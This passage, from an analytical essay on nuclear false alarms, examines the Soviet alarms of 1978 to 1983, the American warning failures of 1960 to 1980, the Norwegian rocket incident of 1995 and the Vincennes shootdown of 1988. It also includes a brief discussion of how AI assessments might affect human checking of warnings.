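The leaders would have had to break it quickly, because Soviet radars should have detected real warheads 10 to 15 minutes after launch and would have detected none. To start a war over this alarm, the leaders would have had to assemble, agree that five reported missiles were a real attack, issue the preliminary command and order a launch, on satellite data alone or despite blank radars. Blair's argument about the leaders' vulnerability explains why they might have hurried, but it does not show that they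 would have acted in time or that everyone on the call would have agreed.

The closest test of what happened when a false alarm got past the first crew came on 13 January 1978. While demonstrating the system to a visiting Communist Party official, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a training program that simulated a missile attack from China. He had not told his superiors, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system processed the track of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to start the launch procedure.

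These cases support Podvig's argument, because in 1978 the alarm reached the top of the chain of command and the forces still did nothing irreversible. They are weaker evidence about 1983, when Soviet leaders were more afraid of the United States. Seven minutes was also a narrow margin if anyone had intended to fire before impact.

Podvig's confidence varies. In a 2022 article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he wrote that somebody higher up would certainly have recognised Petrov's alarm as false, but also that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. In his 2025 paper, he wrote only that the alarm would likely have been recognised, which the evidence supports better than certainty. Yet he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button".

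Even a small chance of war would have made Petrov's decision extremely valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that if he had confirmed the alarm there was a one-in-ten chance of the leaders believing it, and then a one-in-ten chance of their firing before any explosion. The risk of war would have been

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. Russia Matters quotes an estimate of roughly 100 million deaths on the first day of such a war. Removing a 1% chance of that would save a million lives on average, although in 99 cases out of 100 there would have been no war to prevent. Podvig also thinks that Petrov deserves praise, partly because Petrov could not know what his superiors would do.

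### What protected the Soviet Union from its own false alarms

If Podvig is right, the main safeguard was a slow procedure with several checks, and Petrov's judgement was one of them. The assessment centres were not fully independent, because they all started from the same satellite data. Radar could not help at first, and the intelligence available that autumn might have made an attack seem more likely. Waiting for explosions was a much better check, because sunlight that causes a false satellite alarm would not also cause explosions.

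The Soviet Union could wait only because its planners expected that enough weapons, and some means of commanding them, would survive an attack. Waiting meant accepting that, in a real attack, nuclear weapons would explode on Soviet territory before the country responded. Leaders who thought their forces would not survive would have had a strong reason to act on the alarm, no matter how many people were checking it.

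In *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2023), Podvig argues that keeping a person in the loop is not enough, because people make nuclear decisions using information that computers have already processed. That was true of Andropov's generals as well as of Petrov.

Russia has since declared a policy that could remove the wait. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government added mass launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons, without stating that the attack had to be nuclear. Podvig suspects that the basic command procedure has not changed, because Russia's geography still leaves its leaders very little time, and the declaration may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. But if Russia does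 adopt launch on warning in practice, he expects false alarms to become more dangerous, because its leaders could fire before any nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack.

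## How were other nuclear false alarms recognised in time?

American officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 mainly by checking the computer's summary against the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. That check could not resolve the alarms of 1960 and 1995, because the sensors had detected real objects and people had to work out what they were. In 1960 a radar in Greenland had picked up the Moon, and in 1995 a Russian radar had tracked a research rocket.

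| Alarm | Cause | What the displays showed | What settled it | Time taken | What forces did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | Dozens of missiles | Officials traced the echoes to moonrise | "Quickly" | Highest alert at the warning command, by one account |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack reached live screens | About 1,400 missiles | Satellites and radars had detected none | Under 6 minutes | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
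| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip changed zeros to 2s | 2, 200, 220 or 2,020 missiles | Sensors had detected none, and the counts disagreed | Minutes to recognise, 33 to end the alert | Bomber crews started engines, and one command aircraft took off |
| 25 January 1995 | A research rocket resembled a submarine missile | One missile | Probably its path, and no launches from American missile fields | About 10 minutes | No confirmed action |

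### How American officers checked a warning

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning system to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The system's centre was NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for attacks on North America from a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers processed the sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the military command centre in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland.

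The satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four posts. An officer in Nebraska could therefore compare NORAD's results with a direct feed from some of the sensors. The northern radars, which watched for intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD.

The designers wanted both satellites and radars to confirm any attack. Sunlight on a cloud can fool a satellite's heat sensor but leaves no track on a radar. Satellites would detect no exhaust from space debris that fooled a radar.

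When a warning came in, duty officers at the four posts joined a conference call to assess it. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls and another 147, about two a week, to assess possible threats to North America. If a threat still seemed possible, they convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

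Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months. Real objects prompted two of them. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and in March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that one missile's possible path had included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 led to the other two conferences.

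### The Moon over Greenland

The oldest and least well documented of the four alarms came on 5 October 1960, when a new early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the radar had picked up "echoes from the moon", and people quickly understood that the report was false. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* adds that the radar reported dozens of missiles and that officials later blamed moonrise over Norway. It also repeats a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, that NORAD went to its highest level of alert. Neither account gives the number of minutes it took to recognise the error.

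A working radar can mistake the Moon for an object within missile range. Radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return, and an echo from the Moon, about 384,000 km away, takes about 2.6 seconds. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, it can match the echo to a later pulse and calculate too short a distance. Checking the raw signal would only have confirmed that something was there. Officers needed information from outside the radar, such as the position of the Moon.

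### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at all four command posts showed an all-out Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the pattern gave operators no reason for doubt because it was what they would have expected of a strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

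NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, designed to look real, when the simulation got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, but investigators never established what had happened. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that they could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but could not get the money.

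In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown wrote that within 60 seconds, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them had found none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Both systems were working normally. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

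Six minutes is short compared with the flight time of an intercontinental missile, but not with that of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast. During the October 1979 alarm, officers telephoned William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, about an apparent launch off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left before it struck. If the November attack had been real and included missiles fired from that close, the first might have landed before the conference reached its conclusion.

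At least ten fighters took off in the meantime, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Brown wrote that nobody had put any nuclear forces on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Forden says missile crews received a preliminary warning. Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote it in secret within two weeks of the event, although he was also defending his own department. He might not have counted a preliminary warning to missile crews as an alert.

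The best-known story about this alarm is less certain. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. A third call cancelled the warning one minute before Brzezinski meant to ring President Carter. The story is poor evidence of how close either alarm came to reaching the president, because Gates had it from Brzezinski and historians disagree on the date. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

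### The chip that wrote 2s

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages failed, and 2s replaced some of the zeros at random.

The first sign came on 28 May. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes false warnings of 2,020 missiles that appeared in Nebraska for six seconds and of 9,000 that appeared in Maryland for about as long. Only NORAD took action, beginning a technical investigation.

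At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, the display in Nebraska showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Staff there rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first warning, the Nebraska display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After another six minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and later 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

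Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers explained that the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so its staff could report that there was no attack but could not see what the others' screens showed. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the procedure for such a conference also required crews to prepare airborne command posts for take-off. The Pacific Command's post took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

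NORAD then added a software check to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error recurred on 6 June, and the new check failed to stop it. The display in Nebraska showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the warning. According to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD chronology, the conference call ended four minutes after the first display. The bombers' alert lasted 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a review by Congress's audit office, lists a threat assessment conference on this day too. However, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (The White House, 1980), written that evening, says that officers kept the alarm below that level.

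The chip is the accepted cause, but a fault that only wrote 2s would not produce a count of 9,000 missiles, or the count of six that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. Brown wrote to Carter in July that engineers had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Why the raw data settled the American cases

The false missiles on American screens in 1979 and 1980 came from equipment further along the chain than the sensors: a simulation in 1979, and the unit that turned results into messages in 1980. A satellite's direct feed did not pass through either, so it could not contain the error. When the display showed 1,400 missiles and the feed showed none, the likeliest explanation was that something between the sensors and the display had created them.

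The officers could treat a blank screen as evidence against an attack only if they knew the sensors would have detected one. It therefore mattered that the satellites, radars and their communication links were all working normally. The size of the supposed attack also helped, because a satellite might miss one missile but was very unlikely to miss 1,400. Petrov's blank picture in 1983 was weaker evidence because his crew were looking for only five missiles.

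Checking a warning against the raw data is of little use when the sensor has detected something misleading. At Thule, the raw data included radar echoes from the Moon. In such cases, officers need a different kind of sensor or knowledge that sensors cannot supply.

### A real rocket from Norway

Early on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 km, heading towards the North Pole and away from Russia. The Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border, detected it and by all indications raised an alarm.

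Forden and colleagues worked out why the rocket looked like a Trident, an American submarine missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, trailing the rocket much as a Trident's spent first stage would. The fourth stage then reached about the same height and speed as a Trident with its second stage firing. The rocket also dropped its nosecone at a similar height to a Trident.

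The single apparent missile in 1995 was harder to dismiss than the five in Petrov's 1983 alarm, because one Trident on that course could have been the start of a larger attack. The rocket crossed the path that American missiles would take from their silos to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion high on that path could have blinded Russian radars to the missiles that followed.

Such an attack should have been visible to the Russian satellites watching the American missile fields. Forden and colleagues believe that these satellites showed no launches and that this persuaded Russian leaders that the rocket was harmless. But the satellites could not reliably detect Tridents launched from the oceans, which may explain why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point. By the same analysis, Tridents from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow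 less than ten minutes after radar first detected them. No Russian record of the assessment has become public, so this account is inferred from what the sensors could have shown.

The evidence does not support Forden's claim that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full-scale attack. The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk to military leaders. Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm this, and found some evidence that aides showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked that same day. Even if the leaders did confer, there is no account of them issuing the preliminary command that would have made a Russian attack possible.

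Norway had announced the launch in advance, and the notice would have settled the question immediately, but it probably never reached the radar's operators. They would have had little reason to guess the truth, because the rocket was much larger than any previously launched from Andøya.

### Did the safeguards work, or did they cause the alarms?

Brown told Carter that the November 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because officers had got the right answer from separate warning paths and people had been able to override the computers' mistakes. Hart and Goldwater reached much the same view of the June 1980 false alarms. They wrote that the total system had "worked properly", because people had corrected the equipment, and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

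Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, disputes this optimism in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argues that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents, because each one adds parts that can fail and connections that its designers may not foresee. People may also take less care if they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen occasionally in systems this complex. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he also thinks that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting faults in the design of the command system.

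Much in the records from 1979 and 1980 supports Sagan. The message that filled with 2s was meant to check that the lines were working. The simulated attack was part of a test meant to make the software more reliable, and the U.S. Space Force says it was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. On 6 June, engineers' search for the fault behind the previous alarm led bomber crews to start their engines. A conference that an officer called to calm things down resulted in an aircraft taking off over the Pacific.

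NORAD would not necessarily have been safer without these precautions. If it had not tested its lines, one could have failed unnoticed, and a real warning might not have got through. The fault was that the test message differed from an attack warning only by its zeros. Direct sensor feeds were also a form of redundancy, and they allowed officers to reject the false warnings by giving them a second source of evidence without adding anything to the first.

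The checks might not have worked on a worse day. Sagan points out that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the two countries had been in a crisis. The first is plausible, since the Soviet training launches came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost the best of their three reasons for disbelieving the alarm. They would still have had the nonsensical numbers as a reason for doubt, but officers did not have that reason in November 1979, when the numbers made sense.

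The consequences of a mistake may also have been growing. Bruce Blair, who thought Soviet leaders would have acted on Petrov's alarm, believed that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war planners adopted an option to launch missiles while an attack was under way. He argued that commanders had previously put more weight on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

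After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

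### What June 1980 suggests about AI in warning systems

Podvig, in an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, is more critical of the response in June 1980. The officers had direct data showing that there was no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He thinks there was no good reason to hold the conference calls on either day, let alone the threat assessment conference on 3 June. In his view, the officers followed their checklists instead of using their judgement. The checklists had no entry for a malfunctioning machine, and nobody felt able to add one on the spot.

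This is too harsh on some of the officers. Brown explained that the Strategic Air Command started engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack. Starting them on 3 June does not show that anyone believed the display. The alert on 6 June is harder to defend. By then everyone knew that the system was producing false warnings, and the bombers stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call ended.

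Podvig then asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a row of numbers. Ringing NORAD might not have helped, because its staff might not have known how the system reached its conclusion. In June 1980, officers had three reasons to disbelieve the warning, and two of them were that the numbers were incoherent and that they differed between posts. An AI system could be wrong in a way that looked coherent, and send the same wrong picture to every post, as the simulation did in 1979. Officers could then check the warning only by comparing it with the sensor data, and only if the designers had kept a feed that did not pass through the AI.

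Podvig puts more weight on the layout of the command network and the assumptions behind it than on AI. If planners assume that an enemy may attack at any minute, they will write that into the checklists, and it will also affect what officers regard as sound judgement. His example is Hart and Goldwater, who noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June and worried whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An officer who has learned to expect that trick may treat an obvious malfunction as the start of an attack.

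### What the repairs left undone

After the November 1979 alarm, NORAD banned anyone from connecting a test computer to the main system without advance warning. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. But similar errors occurred on two consecutive days in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March the computer at a new radar site took a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. Staff recognised both errors at once. Before the second test, NORAD had given everyone 72 hours' notice and opened a voice line between the posts. These new precautions did not prevent the mistake, but they made it easy to spot.

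The more thorough remedy was a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million. It could not have prevented the June alarms, which had nothing to do with testing. NORAD addressed those by changing the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. Engineers also added error checks on outgoing messages and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Officers in Nebraska had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. According to Budura's chronology, the new rules required them to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly. This made a needless alert less likely but could leave the bombers less time to respond to a real attack.

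The computers themselves took much longer to fix. The GAO described a system of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions that was five years behind schedule. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD also had no uninterruptible power supply. A power failure was more likely to make the system miss an attack than raise a false alarm, and correcting the message format did not reduce that risk.

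Investigators disagreed about why the computers were so poor. Hart and Goldwater blamed purchasing rules that made NORAD buy warning computers the same way the military bought payroll machines. The GAO found no evidence for this and blamed divided management and the order to use standard equipment. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers and was still waiting for its power supply. The GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that none of the five modernisation programmes it examined had any phase in operation after almost eight years. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980, though without setting off alerts.

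Norway changed its notification procedures after 1995. The United States and Russia planned a joint centre near Moscow for sharing early-warning data, but American defence officials admitted to Forden that the centre would only have made it easier to pass on the notice of the Norwegian launch. He doubted it could do more, because Russia would never trust the United States to report an American attack.

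## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner in 1988?

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 because its officers believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. It was an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly recorded the climb and the airliner's civilian IFF code, and the errors came from the crew. In 1979 and 1980, by contrast, American officers had rejected false warnings by checking what the sensors had detected.

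Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His report appears in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), with comments by two superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Fogarty was not independent, because he worked for Crist, whose command was responsible for American forces in the Gulf. But he had the ship's data tapes, from which analysts reconstructed the flight second by second. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, also investigated. In its pleading to the International Court of Justice, *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), Iran quotes ICAO's report and complains that much of it came from the American one without corroboration. Agreement between the two inquiries is therefore weaker evidence than agreement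 between independent inquiries would be.

The finding that the airliner was climbing still holds, and witnesses on another American ship supported it. It also embarrassed the Navy. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour.

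### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, revised rules of engagement allowed American captains to fire without waiting to be shot at. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The Vincennes had been in the region for about six weeks and had never been in combat.

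That morning a helicopter from the Vincennes reported fire from Iranian gunboats. At 10.13 a.m. Iranian time, the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery began shooting at the boats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The cruiser's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy".

About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor, a petty officer, announced an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The air-warfare officer, the captain's main adviser on aircraft, then told the regional commander that the Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the fighter turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Another officer jumped up and said the plane might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

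Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats. A round had jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned so hard to bring the other gun round that books and equipment fell off the consoles. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat. The ship launched its missiles when the airliner was 10 miles away, and they hit it at 8 miles.

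The recorded altitudes below come from the data tapes. The crew's figures are what individual operators later told the inquiry they remembered, and may differ from what they said at the time.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude Aegis recorded (feet) | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, by one operator |
| 20 | 10,000 | A descent, by two operators |
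| 15 | About 11,000 | 11,000 feet by one operator, 7,700 by another |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 10,000 feet and falling by one operator, 7,800 by another |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | About 7,000 feet, by one operator |

The crew were right that the airliner was accelerating, as airliners do after take-off, but it reached only about 385 knots, not the 445 given in the ship's report that evening.

The same report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of that figure to the airliner's fall, when it passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. The operator apparently remembered a real reading but was mistaken about when it appeared. This cannot explain every report of a descent, because some came before the launch. Crowe put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

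### A military code from the wrong place

Airliners answer IFF (identification friend or foe) challenges in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is purely military, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus that could transmit it. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. Yet the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code, 1100, and identified the aircraft as an F-14.

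The operator was using a separate IFF indicator, which picked up replies from a chosen distance. When he selected the airliner at take-off, the indicator covered the area around Bandar Abbas. As the airliner moved towards the ship, the indicator kept covering that area until he adjusted it by hand. Fogarty found that he had left it there for almost 90 seconds. If a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas had replied in that time, its code would have appeared on the indicator as though the airliner had sent it.

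A ship would not normally receive a signal from the ground at that distance, but that morning a layer of air above the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them further than usual, an effect called ducting. The inquiry established that the airliner did not send the military code and that the main Aegis computer never recorded one for it. It did not identify the aircraft that had replied, and Crist called the explanation plausible but not proven.

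Another petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, challenged the aircraft again and received only a civilian reply. This should have made the crew reconsider their identification, although it could not prove the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes. By then someone had typed "F-14" beside the track, so the crew's mistaken identification appeared on a large screen.

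Much of the other evidence against the aircraft fitted an airliner equally well. It was flying almost straight at the Vincennes, but the ship had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so any airliner on the route would have approached it. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre line. That was still inside the airway, which was 20 miles wide, but the air-warfare officer's screen showed the airway as a single line.

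The timetable should have helped, because the identification supervisor checked it when the track appeared and Flight 655 was the only departure listed before 12.40 p.m. Crowe nevertheless counted the flight's lateness against it. Iran objected that 9.50 was the scheduled time for leaving the terminal and that take-off normally followed 10 to 15 minutes later, so the real delay was small.

The airliner's failure to answer warnings was also weak evidence that it was hostile. By Iran's count, seven of the eleven warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. ICAO concluded that, of the other four, only the last was specific enough for the pilots to recognise that it was meant for them. It came 39 seconds before the aircraft was destroyed, and the pilots spent 11 of those seconds talking to controllers at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty also thought that the pilot was probably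 not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

### How a climb became a descent

Rogers and his senior officers relied heavily on four large screens, each about a metre across. The screens showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small text display at each console, alongside the track's range, bearing, speed and IFF codes. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with a later one.

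This can explain why busy officers did not notice the climb, but not why people reported a descent when the altitude readings were going up. Fogarty suggested that the information coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so either mistake would have made a climbing airliner seem to be descending. Fogarty thought this entirely possible, but could not show that it had happened.

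Later analysts proposed that a reassigned track number had led the crew to another aircraft's data. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the number later changed to 4131. About two minutes before the Vincennes fired its missiles, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. An operator who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude and speed. In the usual version of the hypothesis, the other aircraft was descending.

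Fogarty's timeline gives this idea some support. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds. The other aircraft was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the ship reported for its target. Anyone who saw that altitude and then the airliner's real altitude of about 9,000 feet would have thought the target had descended. One operator remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles, followed by a descent, but the timeline does not show that he looked at the other track.

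There is no direct evidence that this mistake influenced the decision. The timeline gives only one altitude for the distant aircraft, so it does not show a descent, and it does not attribute a report of a descent to the operator who called up the old number. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared a track number on the data link and concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred there, but an operator could still have used an out-of-date number. Analysts could not recover from the tapes what the people who mattered most to the decision (Rogers, the air-warfare officer and the tactical action officer) had called up on their consoles, so it is not known whether any of them used the old number.

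Fogarty put more weight on psychology. He asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's accounts differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an event unconsciously fit what they see to it. On this account, the information coordinator had become certain that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, and he perceived a descent because he expected an attacker to descend. He also thought the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was weak and inexperienced. The information coordinator began calling out updates whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

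Recent experience had encouraged him to expect a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But those figures cover only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge. ICAO reported that 66 commercial flights used Flight 655's airway over much the same period.

Scenario fulfilment is an interpretation, and the two specialists reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed. The idea could explain almost any mistake that matched a person's expectations. The most important errors, the military code, the descent and the excessive speed, do support it, because they all made the aircraft seem more dangerous. Independent errors would probably have made it seem more dangerous in some cases and less in others. But the same pattern could have arisen if one person made a mistake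 and others repeated it.

### What USS Sides concluded

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft on its own radar. Two of its crew read a civilian code and concluded the plane was a "Haj" flight, their name for the regular Iran Air service. They recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember this. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft. The commanding officer, David Carlson, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided the plane was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

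Iran told the court that the Sides had correctly identified an airliner. The two operators had, but Carlson's evidence to Fogarty does not show that he had. He dismissed the aircraft as a threat because of the distance at which it would pass his ship, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of fighter radar signals, and precedent. He could have dismissed an F-14 for the same reasons.

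Another clue was that the aircraft did not react when the Sides aimed its missile-guidance radar at it, which Carlson later called "most unusual" for an attacker. A fighter would probably have detected the beam and manoeuvred, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it.

Sailors on the Sides interpreted the data correctly even after the Vincennes had announced an F-14. But their task was easier, because they were not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at them. The published timeline, which has many deletions, records no message from the Sides telling the Vincennes that the aircraft was an airliner. The Sides instead warned the aircraft on the international distress frequency.

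### Was the crew at fault, or the display?

Crist blamed the air-warfare officer for passing on reports of a descent without checking them. The correct altitude was on the console in front of him, and a quick look would have shown it increasing. The officer told the inquiry that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them. Fogarty had recommended no disciplinary action against anyone, but Crist issued the officer a letter of censure. Crowe advised withdrawing it, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed.

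The case against Rogers concerns how he organised his team as well as what he did that morning. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and filled the vacant post with an officer who had not finished qualifying. The experienced officer also had to relay reports by radio about both the boats and the aircraft, and Fogarty thought this had made it harder for that officer to assess the track. As a result, the ship lost a second check on the operators' information. Rogers knew that one officer suspected an airliner, but he did not look at the altitude himself.

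Iran went further, arguing that nobody could have misread such simple figures. Its pleading cites an article in which Carlson described the Vincennes as consistently aggressive and recalled its nickname, "Robo Cruiser". Carlson had watched the ship for a month, so his view is useful evidence about its reputation, but it does not show that Rogers knew he was firing at an airliner. Fogarty concluded that the officers sincerely believed they faced a fighter.

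Crowe replied that a captain in combat has to trust his team and cannot check every report. This is a better defence of Rogers, who was fighting the boats, than of the officer whose job was to assess aircraft for him. Crowe also doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, because a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked. But Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had already held fire once because a piece of evidence was missing, so a clear report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him hesitate again.

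The IFF error is the strongest evidence against the equipment. When the supervisor selected a track, the indicator kept listening for signals from a different area without making this obvious. Fogarty called the performance of Aegis excellent, but he recommended making the listening area follow the selected track and adding an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe also wanted those screens to show the word "ascending" or "descending". These proposals fit poorly with the finding that Aegis was not at fault. The system had met its specification, but the specification did not ensure that officers got the information they needed in a convenient form. *Machine Failing* traces such problems to the way the military develops its software.

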